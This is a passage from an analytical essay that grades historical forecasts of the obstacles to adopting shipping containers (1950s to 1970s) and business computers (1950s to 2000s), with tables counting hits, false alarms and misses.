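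The US Navy noticed this problem in 1958. It feared that in a war it might have to supply troops using incompatible ships and containers, so it urged American transport companies to discuss a standard. This was grade 2 foresight, although the Navy was worried about war rather than trade. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) soon took up the talks, which lasted most of a decade. They succeeded after McLean let the whole industry use Sea-Land's patented corner fittings without paying royalties.

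By about 1958, somebody had recognised each of the main frictions of the first decade. This evidence comes from a historian writing sixty years later, so it is a poor basis for calculating precision or recall. Nobody he describes said how long the delay would last.

### New York's forecast for 1975

In 1963 the Port of New York Authority, the public agency that ran terminals, bridges and airports around the harbour, published a long-range study of transport in the region. The study found little evidence that container use in foreign trade would grow faster than its slow, steady pace. The Authority was hardly prejudiced against containers, as it had been building a terminal for them at Elizabeth since the 1950s. It admitted the mistake in *Container shipping: full ahead* (1967). By then almost sixty steamship companies offered some kind of container service from New York, and twelve of them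 were due to receive a total of 64 new container ships.

The Authority blamed part of the earlier delay on shipping lines telling each other that foreign countries weren't ready for containers, which had put them off trying. In late 1965 and early 1966 several companies announced services from New York to Europe anyway, and their competitors felt they had to follow. The advantages of containers had been known for years, but no line had acted on them until it risked losing customers to another.

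The 1967 study lists four deterrents to further growth:

- restrictive regulation by the US government
- incompatible equipment
- ports, roads and railways abroad that were not ready
- foreign governments that did not welcome containers

The Authority expected all of them to weaken. US Customs was already inspecting some containers away from the piers, although it had no long-term plan for sending them to thousands of destinations. An American committee had agreed on standard sizes, and the government required them for any new container ship that received a construction subsidy. The Authority thought poor countries would take longer because their roads, railways and wharves were bad.

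The Authority did not count labour as a deterrent. Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had accepted containers in return for higher wages and pensions, and those in New York had won a guaranteed annual wage. The Authority wrote that no regular longshoreman had lost his job because of containers and that the work had become safer.

The forecast is unusually explicit. The Authority sorted the port's trade for 1964 by commodity and country, and found that 10.5 million of the 13.8 million long tons of general cargo could have travelled in containers. It expected this quantity to grow to 12.75 million by 1975. It then estimated how much of this cargo would actually travel in containers on each route: 80 per cent for northern Europe; 60 to 65 per cent for the Baltic, the Mediterranean, Latin America and the Far East; and 25 per cent for Africa, Australasia and the rest of Asia.

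That gave 7.2 million tons, although the separate routes add up to only 6.9 million, a small unexplained error. The Authority then added about 22.5 per cent for military cargo, cargo diverted from other ports and new trade. This brought the forecast to 8.8 million tons, almost half of all the general cargo it expected in 1975. The Authority itself called the added cargo speculative, and it made up nearly a fifth of the 8.8 million tons.

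The Authority's forecast was probably of the right order of magnitude, but the figures below can't show whether it was somewhat too high or too low. The agency, by then renamed, handled 11.6 million long tons of general cargo at its six marine terminals in 1975, according to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey's *1975 Annual Report*. The report's summary does not separate containers from other cargo, and it excludes piers that the agency didn't run. The closest check is an advertisement for the agency in IAPH (1975), the journal of an international association of ports, which put the number of containers handled at the agency's facilities in 1973 at more than 700,000. They would have held 8.8 million tons at an average of 12.6 tons each, which is about a full load for a 20-foot box and well below the limit for a 40-foot one. Some were surely empty, however, and others carried domestic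 cargo to Puerto Rico, which the forecast left out.

The agency's forecasts got worse once containers had begun to succeed. In 1969 one of its planners, Maurice de Picciotto, said that the port had handled 4.5 million tons in containers the year before and would handle more than 15 million by 1975, according to Commercial Motor's *Port of New York's growth*. He may have included domestic cargo. Even so, if every ton at the agency's terminals in 1975 had been in a container, other piers would have had to handle at least another 3.4 million tons in containers to reach his forecast. In March 1975, during a recession, the agency and New York City agreed to build no more container berths for ten years.

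### The British debate of 1966 and 1967

Britain had fewer container services than the United States, but debated them more. The British Transport Docks Board, which owned about a third of the country's dock capacity, commissioned a report from McKinsey, which concluded in June 1967 that containers could cut total transport costs by 50 per cent. In October the Board's chairman, S. A. Finnis, told the Institute of Transport that converting all of Britain's main ocean routes might cost £600 million, and that some estimates put the savings as high as £250 million a year (Commercial Motor, *£600m that could be the cost of the 'container revolution'*, 1967). On those figures, the savings would cover the investment in less than two and a half years.

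Such a short payback assumes that the savings begin as soon as the money is spent. Several people gave reasons to doubt this, mostly to do with the customers rather than the ships.

J. C. Stodart of the Port of London Authority said that at least 80 per cent of Britain's export shipments of general cargo weighed less than 6 tons, half the load of a 20-foot container. He concluded, according to Commercial Motor's *Container Snags, Forecast* (1967), that these shipments would have to travel by ordinary truck to a depot, share a container with other people's goods, and be sorted out again at the other end. The exporter would save much less on packing than the advertisements promised.

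Stodart counted shipments, but large shipments made up a greater share of cargo by weight. Kay and Pemberton put the average British shipment at about 2 tons. If exactly a fifth of shipments weighed 6 tons or more, a hundred shipments would weigh 200 tons, and the twenty large ones would weigh at least 120. More than half of the cargo by weight could then have gone in boxes that a single exporter filled at least halfway. Containers could therefore carry much of the trade even while most exporters had no direct use for them.

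In *Container Drill* (1967), a columnist for the road haulage magazine Commercial Motor worried that manufacturers would not adapt to containers. Supporters said containers would impose "discipline". Manufacturers accepted discipline inside their own factories, he noted, but they expected transport to fit around them. Most of their premises would need drastic changes before they could take a container. They already kept trucks waiting for hours, at a cost that hauliers put at £100 million a year or more, and he saw no reason why they would treat an expensive container any better. He added that tankers and tipper trucks had also needed special equipment, but their benefits had been so obvious that nobody commissioned a survey to prove them.

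Kay and Pemberton gave the most complete account of the difficulties. They counted at least eight "standard" container sizes in use, with fittings that no single lifting frame could handle quickly. Shipping companies charged different rates for different goods, which complicated pricing for a container with mixed contents. Few firms had enough traffic to own containers, so most would have to hire them, and the owners would have trouble finding return loads. They also thought that grouping small shipments would save money only after container traffic passed a certain threshold. Until then, the firms involved, many of them competitors, would have to encourage container use while earning little from it.

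Kay and Pemberton compared containers with business computers, which had disappointed many of their American buyers and were only then starting to pay off "after a long period of trial and error". They expected the same of containers. This is only a grade 3 forecast, because they did not say how many years it would take.

McKinsey later reviewed its own predictions. In a July 1966 report for the Docks Board, which TT Club quotes, it had suggested that ships might one day carry more than 10,000 containers, when the first purpose-built ships held about 1,000. By 2017 the largest new ships had room for more than 21,000. This forecast could hardly fail, though, because McKinsey made it conditional on container ships growing as tankers had, and the quoted passage gives no date. McKinsey also correctly predicted that shipping lines would build too many ships and go through booms and busts. According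 to FreightWaves' *McKinsey forecasts the next 50 years of container shipping*, the firm admitted that it had been badly wrong in calculating that no more than 25 container ships would be needed to carry all the general cargo between Europe and North America. New York's count of 64 vessels in production should have been a warning in 1966, even though not all were for the Atlantic and some would carry only part of their cargo in containers.

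The claim that costs would fall by half is hard to judge. Rua cites the economist David Hummels, who found that ocean shipping costs hardly changed between 1952 and 1970 and then rose substantially until the mid-1980s, partly because fuel prices increased sharply in the 1970s. Hummels also found that exporters who used containers paid significantly less than those who didn't. McKinsey's claim was about the total cost of transport from door to door, which includes packing, theft and handling on land. Containers may have greatly reduced those expenses, but British manufacturers' freight bills probably didn't halve in the 1970s.

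### The ban at Tilbury

The Port of London Authority planned to make Tilbury, on the Thames estuary, one of the world's leading container ports. Two groups of British shipping companies, Overseas Containers and Associated Container Transportation, equipped a terminal there for their new service to Australia. In January 1968 a committee of the Transport and General Workers' Union banned any further agreements to operate modernised berths until employers had settled pay and conditions for all of London's docks.

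The service's first ship, the *Encounter Bay*, was due to sail from London in March 1969, but the companies moved its loading to Rotterdam. When it returned in May, it could not unload at Tilbury, and dockers at Southampton refused to let the companies use their port to get around the dispute. It went to Antwerp instead.

Barbara Castle, the employment minister, told Parliament in November that the companies were now making the Antwerp arrangement more permanent and seeking higher freight charges to pay for it. According to her account of the negotiations in Hansard (1969), employers had offered most dockers a standard wage of £33 10s. a week in return for shift work and flexible manning, and the dockers had rejected this by 3,090 votes to 2,442. Employers could not dismiss dockers without the Dock Labour Board's approval, and men who left voluntarily could receive up to nearly £2,000. Castle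 and several MPs from different parties agreed that the dockers were worried less about pay than about whether there would be any work.

Dockworkers were right to worry. *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (LSE Business Review, 2017) shows that employment on British docks collapsed after containers arrived. Older ports such as London declined while Felixstowe grew.

The Port of New York Authority could have foreseen this from its own figures. It expected the cargo suitable for containers to grow by 22 per cent between 1964 and 1975, while a container berth could handle more than four times as much as a good conventional one. Unless a container berth needed several times as many men, the port would need far fewer of them. The Authority observed that no regular longshoreman had lost his job, but few ships carried containers in the period it was describing. Its agreement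 with one set of dockworkers had held, and it seems to have concluded that money would settle the matter elsewhere. It had also looked into possible labour trouble in Europe and the Far East, but still left labour off its list. Neither Kay and Pemberton nor the columnist who worried about customers' habits mentioned that dockers might refuse to work the new terminals.

The delay mostly affected London, however. A member of Parliament pointed out that 11 of Tilbury's 13 container berths were working normally. The Australian cargo still crossed the ocean in containers, but Antwerp handled it instead. A strike against one port does much less harm to a technology when ships can use another, although British exporters paid for the detour.

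### Fast ports and slow exporters

Rua assembled records of when 145 countries built their first container port and of how much container cargo passed through 684 ports. Half of the countries had a container port within about 20 years of McLean's first voyage. By comparable estimates, trucks took 35 years to reach half of the countries in the sample, cars 44 and freight railways 79. By 1983 almost 90 per cent of the countries had a container port. But exporters were slower to use them, and the share of general cargo shipped in containers did not begin to rise quickly until the late 1970s.

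Her explanation is that containers were cheaper for each ton but more expensive to start using. A firm had to adapt its warehouse, its stock control and its delivery schedules, and it paid for this whether it shipped a little or a lot. In its simplest form, a firm gains by switching if

tons shipped per year × saving per ton > extra fixed cost per year

Suppose containers save $10 a ton and the new arrangements cost a firm an extra $20,000 a year. Only firms that ship more than 2,000 tons a year will use containers. If the fixed cost falls to $5,000, firms that ship more than 500 tons a year will use them too, even if the ships and ports do not improve.

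Several developments brought the fixed cost down. The ISO approved its standard in 1967, so firms no longer had to manage many different kinds of boxes. Leasing companies expanded from the 1970s. Carriers didn't offer space in shared containers until the 1980s, and these services were at first infrequent and extremely expensive. So small exporters still had much the same problem more than a decade after Stodart described it in his speech. Rua infers the fixed costs from how slowly firms switched rather than observing them, so her work supports the columnist's point about customers' premises but doesn't prove it.

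A country's decision to build a container port depended partly on its trading partners, because a port is of little use for foreign trade if none of them has one. Each new port therefore makes the next more worthwhile. Rua found that countries were more likely to build if they had higher incomes, traded more with the United States or could expect a lot of container traffic. Once a country had a port, its exporters used it more if the country had a longer railway network and if its trading partners that already used containers were large and rich.

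In its forecast, the New York Authority was right that poor roads and railways would hold containers back, but it underestimated how soon poorer countries would start using them. India, Nigeria, Colombia, Peru and the Philippines all had a container port before 1971. Governments did not obstruct containers. According to a passage in Levinson's longer history that Rua quotes, the public bore the risk and expense of building every major container port of the 1960s and 1970s except Felixstowe and Hong Kong.

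### Hits, false alarms and bad timing

The table covers obstacles to the spread abroad that people had named by the end of 1967.

| Obstacle or friction | Who named it | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most shipments are too small for a container | Kay and Pemberton; Stodart | 2 | Hit |
| Grouping small shipments pays only above a threshold of traffic | Kay and Pemberton | 3 | Hit |
| Few firms can own containers and fill them both ways | Kay and Pemberton | 2 | Hit, eased by leasing |
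| Ships, berths and depots need heavy investment | Kay and Pemberton; Finnis | 1 | Hit |
| Customers' premises and habits are unsuitable | Columnist in Commercial Motor | 2 | Hit |
| Poor countries lack ports, roads and railways | Port of New York Authority | 4 | Hit |
| Containers and fittings are incompatible | Kay and Pemberton; Port of New York Authority | 2 | False alarm, removed by the standard of 1967 |
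| Late documents cancel the time saved | Kay and Pemberton | 2 | False alarm |
| US regulation may be restrictive | Port of New York Authority | 2 | False alarm |
| Foreign governments may be unwelcoming | Port of New York Authority | 1 | False alarm |
| Pacific routes are not viable | Doubters whom Levinson describes | 1 | False alarm |
| Dockworkers refuse to operate new terminals | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |
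| Expensive fuel absorbs some of the savings | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |

Six hits, five false alarms and two misses give a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent. Recall is higher because the count pools several writers who noticed different things. Kay and Pemberton alone had four hits and two false alarms, a precision of 67 per cent, and named half of the eight frictions. Of the four deterrents on New York's list, only the lack of facilities abroad was a lasting friction. The Authority was planning 37 container berths on Newark Bay and had good reason to believe that the remaining difficulties were for others to solve and would soon pass.

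Whether the warning about incompatible equipment counts as a correct forecast depends on the cutoff date. The Navy gave the warning in 1958, and incompatibility was the main obstacle of the following decade, so it counts at the first cutoff. By the second, the problem was nearly solved, and anyone who repeated the warning in 1967 was describing a past problem, although some lines kept their nonstandard container sizes for years.

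Kay and Pemberton thought that paperwork delays could easily cancel all the advantages of containers. Fifty years later, McKinsey still listed cumbersome document flows among the industry's inefficiencies, as FreightWaves reports. This lasting problem did not stop containers from taking over the trade.

No forecaster was accurate about timing for long. The Authority was much too cautious in 1963, roughly right in 1967 and probably too hopeful in 1969. Kay and Pemberton warned against assuming that specialised ships would quickly replace ordinary ones. They were too pessimistic about ships and ports but closer to the truth about small exporters, who went through a long period of trial and error. Shipowners were no more certain than the forecasters. In 1967 the British company P&O took delivery of three advanced conventional cargo ships, while a consortium to which it belonged ordered six large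 container ships for the Australian trade.

The forecasters had more trouble predicting what would speed up the spread of containers. New York listed competition between shipping lines, and correctly expected that companies that had invested in container ships would work to remove obstacles. But none of the forecasts written before McLean gave away his patents allowed for the Vietnam War or for his decision, which helped end a decade of argument over fittings.

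In 1967 Sea-Land won a contract from the US Defense Department to supply American troops in Vietnam by container ship. The Authority had considered military cargo only as extra tonnage for New York, most of it bound for Europe and the Mediterranean. It had named the trade imbalance with the Far East as one of the most serious problems on that route. New York received almost twice as much cargo suitable for containers from there as it sent, so many containers would go out empty. The Vietnam contract gave Sea-Land cargo for the outward voyage and also paid for the return. From 1968 Sea-Land's ships stopped in Japan on the way home to load televisions and stereos.

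## Business computing, from the 1950s to the 2000s

In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review for the *New York Times*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for more than thirty years, yet productivity was growing more slowly than when they started. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. Productivity growth recovered in about 1995, and many economists thought the gains from computers had finally arrived, but growth fell again after about 2004.

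The two disappointments need separate cutoff dates. The cutoff for the late payoff is about 1970. By then, large companies had used computers for some fifteen years and their managers had begun to complain, but few people had noticed any weakness in national productivity. The cutoff for the slowdown after 2004 is the end of 2001, when the dot-com boom was over but productivity was still growing quickly.

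### Rapid adoption and slow productivity growth

Companies readily bought computers. The industry's revenues rose from $600 million in 1960 to $7 billion in 1968, or 36 per cent a year, according to History of Computer Communications. Computers made up 3.3 per cent of American business spending on new plant and equipment in 1963 and 6.3 per cent in 1967.

Productivity growth slowed while computers spread. David reports that output per hour in private business outside farming grew by about 3.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 per cent from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8 per cent from 1988 to 1996. Growth was weakest after Solow's remark, when the oil shocks of the 1970s were long past and most office desks had a computer.

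William Bowen complained before Solow did. Strassmann (1997) identifies Bowen's 1986 *Fortune* article, "The Puny Payoff from Office Computers", as the first widely noticed challenge to the value of office computers. Two years into the recovery, Strassmann still maintained that companies' spending on computers was unrelated to their performance.

### Forecasts of the computerised company

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They expected specialists to use computers and mathematical methods to plan middle managers' jobs, much as specialists had planned factory workers' jobs under scientific management. They also expected many middle managers to lose status and pay, and top executives to take back decisions that large companies had delegated. Almost 25 years later, there was still little published evidence of these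 changes.

The same year Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, wrote that recent research would bring the computer to "the very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgement and intuition. Myers, who quotes this passage in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, had noticed by 1967 that such forecasts extended the rapid progress of the 1950s into the 1980s. In 1960 Simon went further and predicted that within 25 years machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation. But he expected companies to use machines only where they had the greatest cost advantage over people, and people to do the rest. Simon was badly wrong about the technology, but he saw that companies would not necessarily use a machine for a job just because it could do it.

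The US government worried that automation would raise productivity too fast. A national commission, whose members included Solow, reported in 1966 that technical change had sped up, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next ten years. The commission was right that computers would not cause mass unemployment. But it had asked whether demand could keep up with productivity, and from 1972 productivity grew at less than half its earlier rate.

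Computer specialists were more excited. Computers and Automation (1969), a trade magazine, summarised a survey of 88 delegates at a congress in Denmark in November 1968. The delegates expected existing industries to need only half their labour force by the late 1980s, which was very wrong. They also expected computers to control the treatment of patients in major hospitals by 1975. Their forecast that computer prices would fall by a factor of 100 by the end of the 1980s, or about 20 per cent a year, was not far from what happened.

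Manufacturers made the same mistake over shorter periods. General Electric projected that by 1970 three-quarters of all computers would support time-sharing, in which many users work at terminals connected to one machine. According to History of Computer Communications, *Business Week* expected the time-sharing market to grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion five years later. That would have required average growth of more than 160 per cent a year.

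### McKinsey's survey of 36 companies

In 1952 John Diebold, a consultant who popularised the word "automation", argued that companies would have to redesign their products and processes for automatic machinery, not just attach it to what they already did. This was very early grade 2 foresight, but Diebold was promoting automation and did not present the redesign as a reason to expect a long wait.

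McKinsey had evidence by 1968 that companies would have to wait for further gains from computers. It published surveys of business computing in 1963 and 1968, and Computers and Automation reprinted the second in full. The second survey covered 36 large companies in 13 industries, and McKinsey concluded that the computer effort was in trouble at all but a few of the companies. Thirty had practically finished converting their accounting and clerical work, where the savings had been large and easy to count. They were now spending more on computers for smaller returns. One president asked how he could justify further spending when his last three computer applications had not saved a dollar.

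McKinsey's explanation was that later uses of computers differed from the first. When a company computerised its payroll, the work was orderly, the controller ran both the old system and the new one, and the benefit was a smaller clerical staff. A system to control production or stocks required salesmen, designers and plant managers to change how they worked. McKinsey proposed asking of any project whether the company could build it, whether it would return more than it cost, and whether managers would use it. Computer departments were good at judging the first of these, and most companies let them choose the projects.

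The failures on the third test were often mundane. An electric machinery manufacturer considered using its computer to pursue unpaid bills. Retired salesmen already did this by telephoning customers and visiting the worst cases, and the sales vice president refused to change the arrangement. McKinsey expected no progress there until he left, in 1971 at the earliest. The president of a German chemical company turned down a screen that could display any figure in the computer's files, because he already had all the routine data he could handle.

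The survey also found that for every $100 companies spent on hardware, they spent $187 on staff. Only a fifth of the total went on new applications.

McKinsey's warning is grade 3 because it named the obstacle, explained it and said it was already large enough to keep most companies from profiting from computers. It gave no date for the recovery, although the survey contained enough information for a rough estimate. McKinsey also had a commercial interest in concluding that top managers, who hire consultants, should take charge of computers. Its "more successful" companies were just the upper half of its own ranking.

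One of McKinsey's best examples was a maker of construction equipment that had been building its planning system for 12 years. The system cut delivery times by three to five months and reduced the need for direct labour by 2 per cent, worth $2 million a year. If other companies had started comparable systems in 1968 and taken as long, they would have finished in about 1980. Spread over 12 years, a 2 per cent saving is less than 0.2 per cent a year. That figure leaves out the faster deliveries, but even if every company in the country had done as well, the gain might not have been noticeable in the national statistics.

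In McKinsey Quarterly in 1967, the management thinker Peter Drucker called computers "not yet economically important", even though IBM was shipping a thousand a month. The most direct warning is in a text in the archive of the Council of Europe, apparently from the 1960s. Its writer warned that the profit from computer systems might take longer to realise than people generally supposed, and thought the resulting problems would be "transitory".

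In January 1969, Gordon Hyde, the scientific director of a London computer company, wrote to *The Times* that a "dead-weight of punch-card thinking and hardware" would hold back the next generation of systems for some time. American engineers in 1904 had not named the equivalent obstacle they faced, which was old factories that still worked.

### The software conference of 1968

In October 1968 NATO's science committee brought more than fifty software specialists to Garmisch, Germany. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records their discussions. IBM's operating system for its new 360 series had taken at least 5,000 man-years, and large programs regularly arrived late, over budget and full of errors.

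The participants had a good explanation. Edward David of Bell Laboratories said that when a team wrote a program similar to one it had written before, its estimates were often accurate to within 10 to 30 per cent. But manufacturers competed by promising something new each time. He and A. G. Fraser argued in a paper that this combined research, development and production in a single project, so nobody could know in advance how long it would take. Another participant, H. R. Gillette, thought a young industry was simply learning. Stanley Gill saw "no swift and sure way" to improve matters and expected only steady development of existing methods.

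They thought the crisis was in large systems, such as air traffic control or a hospital that put all its work on one computer, rather than in all software. J. N. Buxton estimated that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well, and Kenneth Kolence said that payroll programs, for example, posed no problem. Their warning was therefore narrow, and it fitted McKinsey's findings well, since the routine uses worked but the ambitious ones that were supposed to come next did not. This was grade 3 again. Only Ascher Opler suggested a length of time, saying that manufacturers should promise first delivery of individual products four or five years ahead.

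The participants debated for three hours whether hardware makers should charge separately for software. Opponents argued that a mixture of suppliers would create a "tower of Babel" and that independent firms could never compete with the hardware makers. IBM began to charge separately the following year, and independent firms flourished. Randell later noted in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that the software package industry, which did not exist in 1968, became very successful, while some large custom-built systems still have the old problems. Companies that bought packages avoided much of the risk the conference had described.

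### Four explanations of the late payoff

In his 1989 paper *Computer and Dynamo*, Paul David likened the computer to the electric dynamo. He argued that computers, like electric motors, need so much complementary investment that the payoff takes decades. Along the way, companies run some experiments that fail, and their old assets lose value.

The delay before productivity growth picked up was similar for electric motors and computers, if one counts from the first use of computers in offices. The productivity surge in American factories began about 37 years after their first electric motors. American companies began to use computers for office work in about 1954, and productivity growth picked up 41 years later. Counted from the first microprocessor, in 1971, the delay is only 24 years. Computers also became cheaper much faster than electric motors had, which ought to have shortened the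 delay. The parallel makes a long delay plausible but doesn't show how long it should be.

A simpler explanation is that there were too few computers. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, were two Federal Reserve economists who thought the only puzzle was why people had expected more. They used a standard piece of arithmetic:

contribution to growth = share of income earned by computers × growth of the computer stock

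In the first half of the 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by 17 per cent a year, but computers accounted for only 1.4 per cent of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about 0.24 percentage points a year, which would be barely noticeable in an economy growing at 3 per cent, however well the machines worked.

Oliner and Sichel repeated the calculation in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). By then hardware was contributing 0.6 points a year, and all information technology, including software and communications, 1.1 points. Growth in output per hour had risen from about 1.6 to nearly 2.7 per cent. They attributed about two-thirds of this increase to companies using more information technology and its makers becoming far more efficient.

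This method assumes that a dollar invested in computers earns the same net return as a dollar invested in anything else, which was about 4 per cent in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 64 per cent of its value in a year through depreciation and falling prices, so its assumed gross return was 68 per cent. The method therefore could not show whether companies were wasting their money on computers, as Strassmann believed. Oliner and Sichel acknowledge that it also cannot explain why growth fell in the 1970s.

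Some economists blamed the statistics. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, three service sectors held more than three-quarters of computer inputs. The output of services is hard to measure. If a bank's machines let customers withdraw cash at midnight, the customers are better off, but the bank's measured output may not change.

Measurement error can explain the slowdown only if it grew. Zvi Griliches estimated that industries with hard-to-measure output rose from about half of the American economy in 1947 to about 70 per cent in 1990. If official figures understated these industries' growth by a constant one percentage point a year, the understatement for the whole economy would have risen from 0.5 to 0.7 points, explaining only 0.2 points of a slowdown of about 1.75 points. If computers had doubled the error in these industries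 to two points, the understatement for the whole economy would have reached 1.4 points, and the increase of 0.9 points would explain about half of the slowdown. But nobody has shown that the error grew that much.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 in *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*. Over one-year periods, computers contributed about as much to growth as their cost would suggest. In the version published in 2003, the contribution was up to five times as large over periods of five to seven years. They concluded that the benefits of computers come alongside slow and expensive changes in organisation, which company accounts do not record as investment. Firms that were improving for other reasons may also have bought more computers, so some of the long-run effect may not be due to computing. Even so, the study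 put numbers on much the same mechanism that McKinsey had described in 1968.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this mechanism into a theory of measured productivity, which they circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. They call it the productivity J-curve because measured productivity first falls below true productivity and later rises above it.

In a simplified example that ignores the cost of computers, a company has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $10,000 a year. It buys computers and has five employees spend two years redesigning the work. In each of those years, the company loses $50,000 of production and gains know-how worth the same amount, which adds $10,000 to annual output from the following year on.

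| Year | Staff redesigning the work | Measured output | Unmeasured investment in know-how | Growth in measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | – |
| 1 | 5 | $950,000 | $50,000 | –5.0% |
| 2 | 5 | $960,000 | $50,000 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0 | $1,020,000 | $0 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0 | $1,020,000 | $0 | 0.0% |

In year 1 the company still has 100 employees but sells less. Statisticians see the wages and the missing goods but not the new asset, so they record a fall in productivity. In year 2 the first know-how begins to pay, while the redesign continues. In year 3 the five employees return to making goods and all the know-how is in use, so measured growth jumps. In year 4 there is nothing left to harvest. Each year's figure follows from

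measured growth = (extra output from know-how – increase in know-how investment) ÷ last year's measured output

In year 3, for instance, extra output is $10,000 and investment falls by $50,000, so measured growth is $60,000 ÷ $960,000, or 6.3 per cent. The company made an investment that earned 20 per cent a year, but it never became more efficient in the strict sense. Statisticians could not see the investment, so they recorded a decline and then a surge.

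If thousands of companies do this at the same time, the national figures follow the same path. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity, measured as output relative to combined inputs, was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they counted the know-how that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred the amount of know-how from share prices, because investors valued companies with computers at far more than the computers had cost. The estimate is uncertain because share prices can be wrong for years.

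In 1999 Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve had proposed an earlier version of the idea. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a company's normal work, and calculated that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s. He expected them to add about half a percentage point a year to growth once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel objected that he had exaggerated the costs of transition, since even old computer systems need a great deal of support.

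### The slowdown after 2004

Output per hour in American business grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.5 per cent a year from 2004 to 2019. At the end of 2001, economists disagreed about whether the faster growth would last, and they stated their positions unusually clearly.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, the leading sceptic, argued in 1999 that the whole improvement came from factories that made computers. As Oliner and Sichel set out his calculation, output per hour in those factories grew by 25.1 per cent a year before 1995, when they produced 0.9 per cent of business output, and by 35.1 per cent a year afterwards, when they produced 1.5 per cent. Multiplying each rate by its share gives contributions to national growth of 0.23 and 0.53 percentage points, an increase of 0.3 points. Gordon found no other improvement after he removed the effect of the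 business cycle. New official data later raised the total improvement to 0.5 points, which left 0.2 points for the rest of the business sector.

In 2000 Gordon added an argument about the future, that the most valuable uses of computers had come first and later ones brought diminishing returns, because faster machines did not give people more hours or attention. He also argued that much of what companies did on the internet duplicated what they already did by other means or took customers from competitors. He did not think the internet compared with electricity or the internal combustion engine.

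Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh projected in early 2002 that output per hour would grow by about 2.2 per cent a year over the next decade. Their pessimistic case was about 1.3 per cent and their optimistic one about 2.9. The main uncertainty was how fast computer chips would improve. In the same year, Oliner and Sichel gave a range of 2 to 2.75 per cent and concluded that much, perhaps all, of the recovery was sustainable. Both projections appeared just after the cutoff date but used data from before it.

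David, who called himself a "cautious optimist", expected a strong recovery in productivity, provided that companies and governments coordinated new technology with new organisation and training. He and Gavin Wright had seen early signs of this recovery in 1999. They borrowed the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which raises every industry together, and growth like mushrooms, which spring up in unconnected places. Growth had been yeast-like in the 1920s and mushroom-like in the 1970s and 1980s. If computers were like electricity, the next surge in productivity should spread widely.

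For the first three years the optimists did better. Productivity grew faster than any of the central projections, even though companies had cut spending on computers after the dot-com crash, and Gordon titled his 2003 paper *Exploding Productivity Growth*. The gains spread to retailing, wholesaling and finance. A McKinsey study of the late 1990s had already found large returns from specialised software in retailing, although eWeek's *IT Productivity Falls Short* reports that the study found lacklustre returns on information technology overall and attributed part of the growth to market bubbles.

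After 2004, Gordon's original forecast looked much better. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and came mainly from industries that made information technology or used it intensively. This pattern fits the idea that companies had finished the most profitable changes. It also fits the J-curve, in which a surge ends when companies have gained the returns from their earlier investment.

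Gordon was right about the direction of growth after 2004, and diminishing returns were probably an important reason. He was wrong that the gains would stay within computer manufacturing. Jorgenson and colleagues did best over the period they had set out to forecast. Growth averaged a little over 2 per cent a year from 2001 to 2011, close to their central projection, because fast growth early in the period offset slow growth later. From 2004 to 2019 growth was below their central projection but above their pessimistic case, and it was below the whole of Oliner and Sichel's range. David correctly expected the gains to spread beyond computer makers, but he did not say when the recovery would come or how long it would last. A forecast based on electricity would have had the recovery last longer than the nine years it did.

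### Counting both periods

The table's frictions for the first period are the causes given in the four explanations. Those for the second period are the causes economists have since proposed, which are less settled.

| Period | Obstacle or friction | Who named it | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1970 | Companies must change how they operate | Diebold; McKinsey | 3 | Hit |
| To 1970 | Large software systems arrive late and fail | NATO conference | 3 | Hit |
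| To 1970 | Most of the cost lies in people | McKinsey | 2 | Hit |
| To 1970 | Punch-card systems and habits persist | Hyde | 2 | Hit |
| To 1970 | Computers are too few to matter economically | Drucker | 1 | Hit |
| To 1970 | Software from several suppliers will not work together | NATO conference | 2 | False alarm |
| To 1970 | Independent software firms cannot compete | NATO conference | 2 | False alarm |
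| To 1970 | Executives have no use for a screen on the desk | McKinsey | 2 | False alarm, but right for over a decade |
| To 1970 | Statistics miss improvements in services | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |
| To 1970 | A general fall in productivity growth hides the gains | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |
| To 2001 | The best uses of computers come first | Gordon | 3 | Hit |
| To 2001 | Computer chips may improve more slowly | Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh | 3 | Hit |
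| To 2001 | Gains stay inside computer manufacturing | Gordon | 3 | False alarm |
| To 2001 | Gains are partly a product of the boom | Gordon | 2 | False alarm |
| To 2001 | Methods spread slowly from leading firms to others | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |
| To 2001 | A financial crisis depresses investment | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |

The first period had five hits, three false alarms and two misses, for a precision of 62.5 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent. On its own, McKinsey named only two of the seven frictions and raised one false alarm. In 1968 it did not expect executives to have screens on their desks "any time in the foreseeable future", a forecast that a scorer in 1978 would have called a success.

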